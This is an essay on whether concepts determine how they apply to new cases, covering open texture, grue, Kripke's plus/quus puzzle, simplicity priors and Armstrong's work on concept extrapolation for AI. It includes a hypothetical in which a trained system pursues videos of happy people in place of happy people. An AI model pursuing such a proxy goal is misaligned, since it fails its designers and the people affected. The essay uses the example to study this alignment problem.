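# Whether a concept has a determinate correct extension to new situations

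## The question and the ideas it needs

People learn most of their concepts from examples. A child hears some animals called "cat" and others not, and soon she applies the word to cats she has never seen. This usually works because the new cats resemble the old ones in every way anyone cares about. But sometimes a new case differs from all the earlier ones in a way that seems to matter. Philosophers of language, lawyers and psychologists have each asked, in their own terms, what makes one way of applying the concept to such a case correct, and whether something already settles this or somebody has to decide. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same question, because they train systems on examples and then let them act in situations the examples never covered.

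Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI and formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the problem in a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his example, a system learns what to pursue from videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people to show what to avoid. Its designers want it to make people happy. But "people are happy" and "there are videos of happy people" both fit everything the system saw, and a powerful system that pursued the second would fill the universe with videos.

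The *extension* of a concept is the set of things to which it correctly applies. The *learned cases* are the positive and negative examples from which users learned the concept. In the example, these are the happy and sad videos. A *new case* differs from all the learned cases in a way that might affect whether the concept applies. A happy person whom nobody is filming is a new case, and so is an animated happy face with no person behind it. A *candidate extension* is a way of applying the concept to all cases that is consistent with the learned ones. "Happy people" and "videos of happy people" are both candidate extensions. They agree about every video in the training set but disagree about the unfilmed person and the animation.

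### Four sources of hesitation

Someone who hesitates over whether a word applies may lack a fact. For example, a neighbour may not know whether the woman next door is a mother, but can find out by asking her. The neighbour is unsure because they don't know enough about the woman, not because the concept of a mother is unclear.

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. Whether a fifty-year-old woman is a child depends on which meaning the speaker intended, and the speaker can settle the question by saying which.

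A vague word has borderline cases along a familiar scale. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't help. The speaker also can't settle the matter by choosing a meaning, as she can with an ambiguous word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity less sharply. It counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings are very similar, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two readings of "bat" are unrelated.

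Open texture is the least familiar of the four ideas and the most important for what follows. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for the ever-present possibility that an unforeseen kind of case will leave a concept's application unsettled. One of his examples was a cat that grows to a gigantic size. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. They take an everyday example, "mother", from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Adoption and stepmothers aside, speakers could once assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and reared the baby. Reproductive technology can divide these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask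 which of them is the "real" mother.

Everyone knows in advance that "tall" has borderline cases, and a community could settle them by agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. "Mother" was never vague in this way. Two centuries ago nobody knew that a rule for applying the word was missing, so nobody could have written it.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Open texture and ignorance are easy to confuse. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* includes the complaint that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Two more terms help distinguish open texture from ignorance.

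*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a machine-learning program that learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that sorts by animal gets a perfect score on these pictures, and so does one that sorts by background. The paper defines the set of such rivals as every function *f* available to the learner whose expected error on data like the training data is at most ε, a small tolerance. More pictures of the same sort cannot separate these functions, because they all predict nearly the same thing on such pictures, but one correctly labelled picture of a cow in the desert can.

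The cow case is an instance of *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence considered so far fits more than one candidate extension, though other facts might still decide between them. *Indeterminacy* is a much stronger condition, in which no fact of any kind decides between the candidates. Two candidates that both fit the evidence are enough to show underdetermination, and many arguments about new cases show only this but conclude that the concept's application is indeterminate. To support that conclusion, one would also have to argue that nothing else decides between the candidates, including what speakers would say if asked, their purposes, and the way the world is divided up.

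The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for borderline cases. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could determine whether he is obese. In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed such uncertainty to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", and explicitly denied that it was due to ignorance.

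Armstrong's example involves only underdetermination, because the designers know they wanted happy people but the videos alone don't convey it. But suppose the system then queries the designers about whether "happy" covers a person whom a drug keeps permanently and placidly content. They may have no answer ready, perhaps because they haven't yet worked it out, or perhaps because there is no answer to work out.

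### The possible answers

The most confident view is that something already fixes the extension and inquiry can find it. Shapiro and Roberts describe a common version of this view for words such as "gold", on which the word picks out a kind of thing with a nature of its own. When science discovers that nature, it settles cases that earlier speakers never considered and corrects their mistakes. The philosopher David Lewis's related notion of *naturalness* is the degree to which a property marks a real likeness in the world rather than an arbitrary grouping. Others who hold the confident view look to the users of the concept. They think the extension is fixed by an *idealised verdict*, the judgment that a competent user would give with full information and adequate reflection.

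The extension might also be fixed without anyone being able to know where its boundary lies. Philosophers call this view *epistemicism* when it concerns borderline cases. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, accepts that there is a last day on which a person growing up is still a child. He argues that we can't find that day because knowledge requires a margin for error, and someone who judged correctly right at the boundary would be right by luck. Many philosophers find it incredible that such a hidden boundary exists.

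A more moderate answer is that past use partly fixes the extension. A car in a new colour is still a car without anyone having to decide that it is, but whether the surrogate is the mother may be open. Waismann thought that most empirical concepts are definite in the respects people have had reason to care about and undefined in others. Partial fixing can also mean that past use rules out some candidate extensions without determining which of the rest is correct.

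Finally, perhaps nothing fixes how a concept applies to a new case, so someone has to choose. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can rule one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". The choice need not be arbitrary. According to the Stanford entry, people judge a proposed sharpening of a vague word by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much established usage it preserves, even though none of these makes the sharpening true.

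### Armstrong on splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where features that occurred together in an old picture of the world no longer do so in a new one, and concepts built on them no longer clearly apply. *Concept extrapolation* is the response, extending a concept from the situations in which people learned it to new ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses death as its example. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to observe and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Medical advances then made it possible for patients whose hearts had stopped to be walking the next day. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The definition is now based on the brain, and Franklin and colleagues expect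 that it would have to change again if technology could one day rebuild brains. On their account, a good extrapolation preserves as much of the concept's meaning as possible, but someone still has to decide which features carried that meaning when they no longer occur together.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong puts the cases on a continuum, with the repainted car at one end and upheavals in basic physics at the other. He thinks concepts differ in how many real successors they have. Inertial mass has one, having passed from Newton's physics to Einstein's without serious rivals. The same is mostly true of energy, though he allows that general relativity may be an exception. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity that relates energy to entropy and the felt heat that psychology and neuroscience study. The "air" and "fire" of ancient Greek physics, he says, have none.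 His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree about which things are which. Armstrong asked in reply whether the gas around another planet would be air. He also warns that the history of physics may make concepts seem to carry over more cleanly than they do, since physicists may have discarded rival successors along the way.

His claim about values is more definite. He says there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. People have fragments of preference, formed in many different situations, that contradict one another when anyone tries to write them down as a system. If there were an essence, extrapolating values would mean reaching it. Without one, Armstrong concludes only that no theory guarantees extrapolation will succeed or shows that it must fail. He thinks it has sometimes gone well. A fairly straight line leads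 from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, despite what its writers intended. Legal equality likewise distils many feelings about fairness, which point in different directions depending on how one tells the story. He suspects that if people began again from the same feelings, they might build a noticeably different concept. So Armstrong can call an extrapolation successful without holding that it was the only correct one.

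He also separates preferences that people have but have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More questions will bring out the unexpressed detail, but a person with an underdefined preference has no answer to report and needs some way of arriving at one. Armstrong's slides for *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were both strong and underdefined. He had little need to rank his loyalties while Yugoslavia held together, but its break-up in the early 1990s would have forced him to. If an interviewer had asked him for a ranking in 1985, he might not have had one.

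Armstrong divides extrapolation into two stages, generating candidate extensions and then choosing among them, which correspond to the "diversify" and "disambiguate" of Lee and colleagues. Generating the candidates is harder than it sounds. Suppose a program must classify pictures of one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could classify the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by hundreds of other fragments. New cases help show which of these features are worth distinguishing, because some features that always occurred together no longer do. If pictures of a zero above a one appear, the program needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one, whereas half-digits would make other features matter.

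He thinks that getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than picking it out, and that a system undecided between happy people and videos of happy people has already solved most of the problem. He regards asking a human to choose as only a stopgap for present systems. Other methods include working from an idealised form of human judgment, or acting conservatively, so that the result is acceptable under every remaining candidate. He concedes that conservatism fails when two candidates are direct opposites. He also does not assume that there is always a right choice between candidates, and gives "liberty" as a concept for which there may be none.

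### A test case: surviving Neanderthals

An example from the AXRP interview can also serve as a common test. Armstrong says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is not clear. He considers chimpanzees clever enough to cope in modern society, but rejects the example because they are definitely not human. He then imagines a world where Neanderthals still exist in large numbers. He guesses that they would be less intelligent than us in most ways and perhaps more intelligent in some. They might not share some of our values, especially in social life, and might value things we don't. The question is whether "human", as people use it in "human rights", covers them.

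The question concerns "human" as the word works in "human rights", so the biological usage that sometimes covers the whole genus *Homo*, Neanderthals included, does not answer it. The case also assumes that everyone knows all there is to know about Neanderthal bodies, minds and ways of living, so that ignorance of the facts is not the issue. The positive learned cases are the people whom users of the concept have known or heard of, and the negative ones are chimpanzees, dogs and other animals. One candidate extension includes Neanderthals and another excludes them, and both agree with every learned case. Armstrong mentions drawing the boundary wide or preventing such edge cases from coming into existence, but the second option is no help with a people who already exist.

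The proposed criteria for extending a concept are simplicity, likeness to the learned cases, the structure of the world, the verdicts of competent users on reflection, the concept's purpose, and its fit with neighbouring concepts. Each will have to account for these Neanderthals.

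## Why past use fits many different extensions

The example of surviving Neanderthals raises two candidate extensions of "human", but learned cases usually fit far more than two. In a small enough world, one can count them. Suppose every object is red or blue, smooth or furred, a cube or an egg, and dark or glowing, which makes sixteen types of object. In an example that Armstrong borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone learns the word "rube" from red, smooth, dark cubes and the contrasting word "blegg" from blue, furred, glowing eggs. Each of the fourteen types she has never seen might or might not be a rube, so 2^14 = 16,384 ways of sorting the objects agree with everything she has learned.

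If a teacher tells her that a red, furred, dark cube is a rube, the number of ways she could sort the remaining types falls to 8,192. Only a ruling on all fourteen types she hasn't seen would reduce it to one. If she also notices that her rubes contain palladium and her bleggs vanadium, there are thirty-two types. She has seen two of them, and there are more than a billion ways to sort the other thirty.

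Armstrong gives a formula for one family of these candidates. He imagines rewarding a machine for every rube. Let R(red) be the number of red objects, R(smooth) the number of smooth ones, and so on. On the learned cases these four counts are always equal, so any weighted mixture of them gives the same reward:

αR(red) + βR(smooth) + γR(cube) + δR(dark), where α + β + γ + δ = 1

A rube has all four features and scores 1 whatever the weights are, and a blegg has none of them and scores 0. A red, furred, dark cube has every feature except smoothness, so it scores α + γ + δ, which is 1 − β. If only colour counts, β is 0 and the furred cube scores the same as a rube. If only texture counts, it scores 0, and if all four features count equally, it scores ¾. The weights can also be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, the teacher sorts by colour alone, but the machine learns weights of 1 for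 cubes, ½ each for smooth and dark, and −1 for red. It makes no mistakes in training, but it then gives the furred cube a score of ½ and a blue, smooth, dark cube a score of 2, twice that of a real rube.

Two learners can also agree perfectly without having learned the same thing. Armstrong describes two learners who each attend to a different two of the features, with no overlap. They classify every rube and blegg the same way, and only a new type of object could reveal the difference.

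### Goodman's "grue"

Fourteen rulings settle how to apply "rube" only if objects of the same type always get the same answer. Armstrong also considers a reward for every red object except one rube, which is just like the other rubes. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman built a similar exception into a made-up word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before now.

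Suppose people have observed a thousand emeralds, all of them green, and conclude that all emeralds are green. Call something grue if it is green and has been observed, or blue and has not been observed. The thousand emeralds are also all grue, so people could equally conclude that all emeralds are grue, which would make the emeralds still in the ground blue. Both arguments have true premises and the same form, but people would accept only the conclusion about green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* draws the lesson that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fall under. No emerald has to change colour for the puzzle to arise, since an unobserved grue emerald is already blue.

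The thousand green things from which a child learned "green" were all grue as well. If she had learned the concept grue instead, she would have used the word "green" the same way so far. But Goodman assumes that "green" means green and "grue" means grue, and asks which predictions the evidence supports. In Saul Kripke's puzzle, even the meanings are in doubt.

### Plus and quus

Kripke found his argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and published it in 1982. Blackburn (1984) points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* that Kripke took no position on whether it succeeds.

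Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both functions equally well, so they cannot show which she meant.

The sceptic's argument applies even if she learned a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, rather than a list of answers. She learned the word "count" from a finite number of cases too, so the sceptic can give it a quus-like reading, on which it means something else for heaps of 57 or more. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction she offers to explain "count" in the same way. Kripke also rejects other candidates for the fact that made her mean plus, including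 mental images, special experiences and the simplicity of the addition hypothesis.

This puzzle is about whether any fact settles what a speaker meant, not whether she can know it. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) stresses that the sceptic lets the speaker remember her past use perfectly and gives her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on what she meant. If she still cannot point to a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that there is no such fact. He starts from underdetermination and tries to reach indeterminacy by eliminating every other fact that might decide. The argument also applies to the present, since a speaker who meant nothing definite by "plus" yesterday is no better placed today. Kripke's sceptic ends by declaring that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", a conclusion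 that Kripke himself called insane and intolerable.

### The appeal to dispositions

The most widely discussed reply is that the sceptic overlooks what speakers *would* say. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a speaker can be disposed to answer 125 before anyone has asked her for 68 + 57. On a simple dispositionalist view, she means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum, and she means cat by "cat" because she is disposed to apply the word to cats. This view improves on the appeal to past use, and it rules out quus as Kripke first defined it.

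But the sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for all numbers that Jones could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions fit both functions. This is the *finitude problem*. Blackburn replies that ordinary objects also have dispositions they could never display. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, he thinks, the right answer for an enormous sum is the one that Jones would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use.

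Boghossian, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, rejects the comparison between the glass and Jones. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of object, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody would say the actual Jones has the potential to be world champion. The entry also objects to Blackburn's mention of procedures, because using a procedure is already a way of following a rule, which is what dispositions were supposed to explain.

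The *error problem* arises with small numbers as well. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. Intuitively, she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions fix her meaning, then she means a function like addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. Jared Warren's 2020 version of dispositionalism therefore counts only stable dispositions in normal situations. Jones must be clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted, and as she answers more questions, the ratio of answers other than the sum to answers that are the sum must tend towards zero. Warren can describe all this without mentioning meaning. The Stanford entry objects that the same pattern of answers fits two interpretations. Jones may mean addition and answer correctly, or she may mean some quus-like function and answer incorrectly wherever it differs from addition. To exclude the second interpretation,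 Warren would have to add that in normal situations Jones answers correctly given what she means, and then his account of meaning would presuppose facts about meaning.

For most new cases, the error problem matters more than finitude. A speaker could meet a Neanderthal, and she would presumably say whether he was human. Her answer might be a correct application of the concept or a hasty mistake, and a record of her dispositions alone doesn't distinguish them. So dispositionalists have a reason to consider what she would say under better conditions.

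Kripke's remaining objection, the *normativity problem*, is that dispositions concern what Jones *will* say, whereas the fact that she means addition concerns what she *should* say. Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" implies. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian uses the label "fairly lightly", for the familiar fact that a word's meaning settles which uses of it are correct. On this reading, the normativity problem adds little, because finitude and error already put in doubt whether dispositions can settle which uses are correct. It is a separate objection only if meaning something by a word creates real obligations, which many philosophers deny.

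### The community, and meaning as a basic fact

On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about Jones makes her mean plus, and asks instead when other people may say that she does. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and when her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because a customer buying five apples wants a grocer who counts the way the customer does.

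The sceptical solution describes how people treat one another as adders, but a whole community has also done only finitely many sums, and its agreement so far fits plus and quus equally well. The practice of describing people as adders also follows a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes that the rule in force. The Stanford entry gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" This might be correct whenever Glenn plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct when he plans a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. If no facts about meaning exist, nothing about Glenn or his community favours one rule over the other. Critics such as Boghossian argue on these grounds that the solution relies on the facts about meaning that it gives up.

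George Wilson interprets the solution differently. He accepts that there are facts about meaning but holds that what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". On this view, later use could settle whether "human" covers Neanderthals, although nothing had settled it before. This seems much like open texture, but Wilson's claim is about meaning in general, while Waismann thought existing use already settled most ordinary cases. Wilson's critics reply that his view leads to subjectivism, or that Kripke's sceptic can attack it too.

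Other philosophers hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, images or anything else. Kripke thought this desperate, because it leaves the state mysterious and doesn't explain how a finite mind could be in a state that rules out every quus-like reading. Colin McGinn answered that the sceptic has assumed, without argument, that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. John McDowell traces the problem to the mistaken idea that understanding a word always means interpreting it. If a trained person can apply a rule without first interpreting it, the regress of instructions never starts.

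This seems a reasonable reply to the sceptic, since Kripke never shows that meaning must reduce to something else. But it helps little with new cases. Someone unsure whether Neanderthals are human learns nothing from being told that "human" applies to whatever people mean by it. The basic state might itself leave that question undecided.

### What the argument would prove

If Kripke's argument were sound, it would undermine familiar cases as much as new ones. Nobody thinks 68 + 57 is a hard case or that someone has to decide the answer. The sceptic could choose a function that gives 4 for 2 + 2 until midnight and 5 afterwards, casting doubt on a sum people have done countless times. He would also treat the next ordinary cat the same way he treats Waismann's gigantic one. Someone who claims that "mother" is unsettled for surrogacy but settled for ordinary births needs to find a difference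 between the two that isn't in Kripke's argument.

Refuting the sceptic would not settle the new cases either. Suppose some fact about speakers does make "plus" mean addition. Then 68 + 57 has an answer, because addition has a value for every pair of numbers. But the corresponding fact about "mother" might still not determine who counts as the mother when three women divide the roles between them.

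### Flips without a reason

Daniel Filan put a similar puzzle to Armstrong in the AXRP interview. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than it has ever been, so almost every day is new in at least one respect. Any concept could be applied as usual or in reverse once the next block arrives. Filan asked whether concepts are therefore splintering all the time. Armstrong said they are, but that only a small fraction of the huge number of possible extensions is useful or acceptable.

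Filan then supposed that he had always wanted a high bank balance. One extension of this preference is that he always will. Another is that he wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong advised ignoring such "grue and bleen" cases, in which a concept flips for no apparent reason. If Filan did want his money gone by a certain date, there should be some trace of it, such as his having talked about cashing out.

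Armstrong also suggested averaging the candidates, so that the odd ones would cancel. Filan objected that if something is worth X today, averaging a candidate that keeps its value at X with one that flips it to −X gives zero, and he would end up caring about nothing. Armstrong answered that a drop to zero and a rise to 2X are equally arbitrary changes, and they average to X. But by the same reasoning, a flip to −X must be balanced by a rise to 3X. The method works only if arbitrary changes come in balanced pairs, and Filan asked how a system would get this information unless someone supplied it. Armstrong compared the difficulty to the ordinary problem of induction. He thought complexity could help in choosing a starting assumption, but he didn't want to rely on it too much. He gave more weight to the fact that other human values don't reverse themselves like this, and to how people would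 probably answer if asked whether they wanted theirs to.

Armstrong's approach is a sensible way to find out what people want. It doesn't answer Kripke, whose sceptic would ask what makes those people's words mean what they seem to mean. It also doesn't settle the cases people actually argue about, because ignoring unmotivated flips removes most of the candidate extensions but leaves both of the serious ones. Armstrong admits that human judgment decides which changes are relevant, and the differences between Neanderthals and modern humans in intelligence and social values could clearly be relevant.

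### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, relate Kripke's argument to language models. They fine-tuned several small models on 50,000 sums each, limiting the number of digits, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. One version also received an extra encoding of each number's value, with training signals about digits and carrying. Another received extra position markers that showed which digits belonged in the same column, but nothing about how to carry.

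| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | Correct at 1–2 digits more | Correct at 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number encoding | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

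In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for addition in the prompt and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the rule correctly throughout in only 24 of those 90. Its accuracy fell to 39% on 35-digit sums.

Kripke's argument predicts nothing about anyone's answers, although Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse for a model that has learned only regularities tied to its training range. Kripke's speaker says 125, like everybody else, and the sceptic asks what makes that correct. To mark the models' answers wrong, the experimenters had to assume that "+" means addition. The failures don't show which function a model had learned, since it may have learned something other than addition or, like Smith, learned addition badly. Barman and colleagues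 acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate trouble with applying the rule from trouble with representing longer numbers. They also accept that success on a finite set of sums cannot establish that a model has the rule. Even a perfect score would not have refuted the sceptic, who could always say that the model's function diverges from addition at numbers one digit longer than any in the test.

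The experiments do show that underdetermination has consequences for real learners. All three versions of Qwen3-0.6B trained on numbers of the same lengths, but on the longest sums the plain version got none right and the version with column markers got about a third right. The markers gave no information about how to add, but they changed how the model generalized from its examples to longer numbers.

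## Taking the simplest extension

The learned cases fit a huge number of candidate extensions, and most of the absurd ones need an extra clause. The definition of "grue" needs a time, the definition of quus needs the number 57, and a concept that covers every red object except one particular rube needs a clause excluding that rube. So perhaps a concept extends to new cases in the simplest way that fits the old ones. Scientists often choose between theories on the same principle, known as Occam's razor.

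### Measuring simplicity

The standard measure of simplicity is *description length*. The description length L of a candidate extension is the number of binary digits, or bits, in the shortest computer program that takes in a case and gives that candidate's yes-or-no answer. Mathematicians call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the most general formalisation of Occam's razor they know of.

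The usual rule gives each candidate a weight of 2^(−L) before anyone looks at the cases, where L is the length of its program in bits. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. If one candidate takes 10 bits, a rival takes 25, and both fit all the learned cases, the odds in favour of the shorter one are 2^15, or 32,768, to 1.

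But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language that has the second candidate as a basic command, that candidate might take 3 bits and the first 18, which would make the odds 32,768 to 1 in favour of the second. "Grue" raises the same problem. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the concept with the extra clause.

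The *invariance theorem* limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every candidate x,

|L_A(x) − L_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that can run any program written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of a B program turns it into an A program, so the shortest description in A exceeds the shortest in B by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, so it doesn't depend on the candidate.

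This is reassuring for descriptions millions of bits long, but not for a choice that depends on a difference of fifteen bits. In the example, the two languages differ by 22 bits on the second candidate, and an interpreter for any ordinary programming language is far longer than that, so the theorem allows the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could contrive a language in which a favoured hypothesis is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals are extremely long. They call the question of which languages are reasonable a long-standing open problem.

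Nobody would seriously use such a language, but description length is no reason to reject it, since the favoured hypothesis is as short as it could be. We must be rejecting it because of some view about which terms should be basic, perhaps because people learn them easily or because they mark real similarities in the world. That view then plays a large part in determining which extension we choose.

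### Why more cases do not help

In science, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose that in one language it takes 10 bits to state the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 25 bits to state the hypothesis that it always lands heads. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis. After 15 heads in a row the two are equally probable, and after 25 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second. If the difference in length had been 100 bits instead of 15, it would have taken more tosses to reach the same odds.

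This works because the two hypotheses give different probabilities to the same observation. But candidate extensions agree on all the learned cases, so another case of a familiar kind doesn't change the odds between them. A million more ordinary people and chimpanzees would leave the odds between the two candidate extensions of "human" where the choice of language set them. An authoritative ruling on whether a Neanderthal is human would change the odds, but the simplicity criterion was supposed to provide that ruling. Evidence about what speakers want from the concept might also change the odds, but then simplicity alone would no longer determine the extension.

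### Armstrong's "natural refactoring"

Armstrong faced a version of this problem when he tried to define model splintering formally. He represents a learner's picture of the world by the features it includes, the environments it covers and the probabilities it assigns. A *refinement* is a better picture that covers at least the same environments, often with more features. Each old environment corresponds to one or more environments in the new picture, and q is the map that leads from those back to the old one. If R is the reward in the old picture, a reward R* in the new picture is a *refactoring* of R when

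R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that corresponds to an old one. In other words, R* must give the same score as R wherever the old picture applied. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones are both refactorings of a reward for rubes, and so is counting every red object except one that wasn't in the old picture.

Armstrong introduces the *natural* refactoring to exclude odd exceptions like the last one. A refactoring is natural if a learner can define it simply from the new features and the old reward. The reward splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring. So if counting red objects and counting smooth ones are both simple, and the new picture contains a red, furred cube, the reward has splintered.

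Armstrong acknowledges that he leaves "simply" undefined. If simple means short in some programming language, the choice of language matters again. He notes that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is temperature or divergence from standard temperature. A learner can express "at standard temperature" as zero if the feature is divergence, but has to specify the temperature otherwise.

The order of learning also matters. Suppose a learner notices only colour during training, where every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg. She then enters a world where colours and shapes mix freely, and goes on counting red objects because she has no other feature to use. If she later notices shape, her settled practice of counting red objects extends naturally to her new picture. But if she had noticed shape during training, she would have entered the mixed world with two equally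 natural refactorings. Armstrong therefore advises checking for splintering directly from the training picture, because a series of natural steps can hide a choice that was open at the start.

### Happy people and happy videos

Even when one extension is clearly the simplest, it can be one that nobody wanted. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong concedes this about his happy-videos example, where the unwanted reading is "always the best explanation for the training data because it fits perfectly" and the intended reading ranks below it in "probability, or simplicity, or fit". The rewards went to videos, so a theory about the people in them has to add something about the world outside the videos.

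He still thinks the intended reading should be fairly easy to find. A system with a good model of the world would already represent people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, along with their reactions and hormones. Connecting the videos to these people would be much simpler than connecting them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He hopes that once designers have ruled out the unwanted reading, the next strongest reading will be close to what they meant. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it.

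This is a reasonable hope, but it uses simplicity only to draw up a shortlist. Someone still has to reject the first candidate, and the designers can do so only because they already know they didn't want videos. When the users of a concept are themselves unsure how to extend it, nobody can say that the simplest candidate is wrong.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann studied a related problem, inferring what a person wants from what she does. People make mistakes, so her behaviour depends on two hidden things, her *reward function* R and her *planner* p. R scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and p turns R into behaviour, with all her biases and lapses. Her *policy* π is what she does in every possible situation, and a pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so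 watching her for longer would add nothing.

Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this planner is not so contrived that Occam's razor would rule it out.

They first find a lower limit. Anyone who has a pair that explains the person can work out π by applying p to R, which takes only a short program. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. They then construct three absurd pairs that come close to this limit:

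- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else.
- She always chooses what she wants least, and her reward function gives −1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else.

Each consists of π and a few lines of code, so each is among the simplest explanations available.

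A sensible explanation also has an exact opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If a sensible explanation of a mother's behaviour is that she loves her children and is fairly good at looking after them, a second explanation is that she hates them and is very bad at acting on that hatred. The second is about as simple as the first, since it needs only two changes of sign. In some languages it will even be the shorter one, because reversing it gives back the first, which is then written with the extra minus signs.

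The proof's only requirement for the language is that operations such as changing a sign or applying a planner have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a particular explanation contains information that isn't in π. The conjecture seems plausible, but the problem of the opposite explanation doesn't depend on it.

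The same thing can happen with the meaning of a word. Smith always forgets to carry, so we can read her either as meaning addition and making mistakes, or as meaning some other function and applying it correctly. The second reading may well be simpler, because it has no mistakes to account for, but nobody would accept it.

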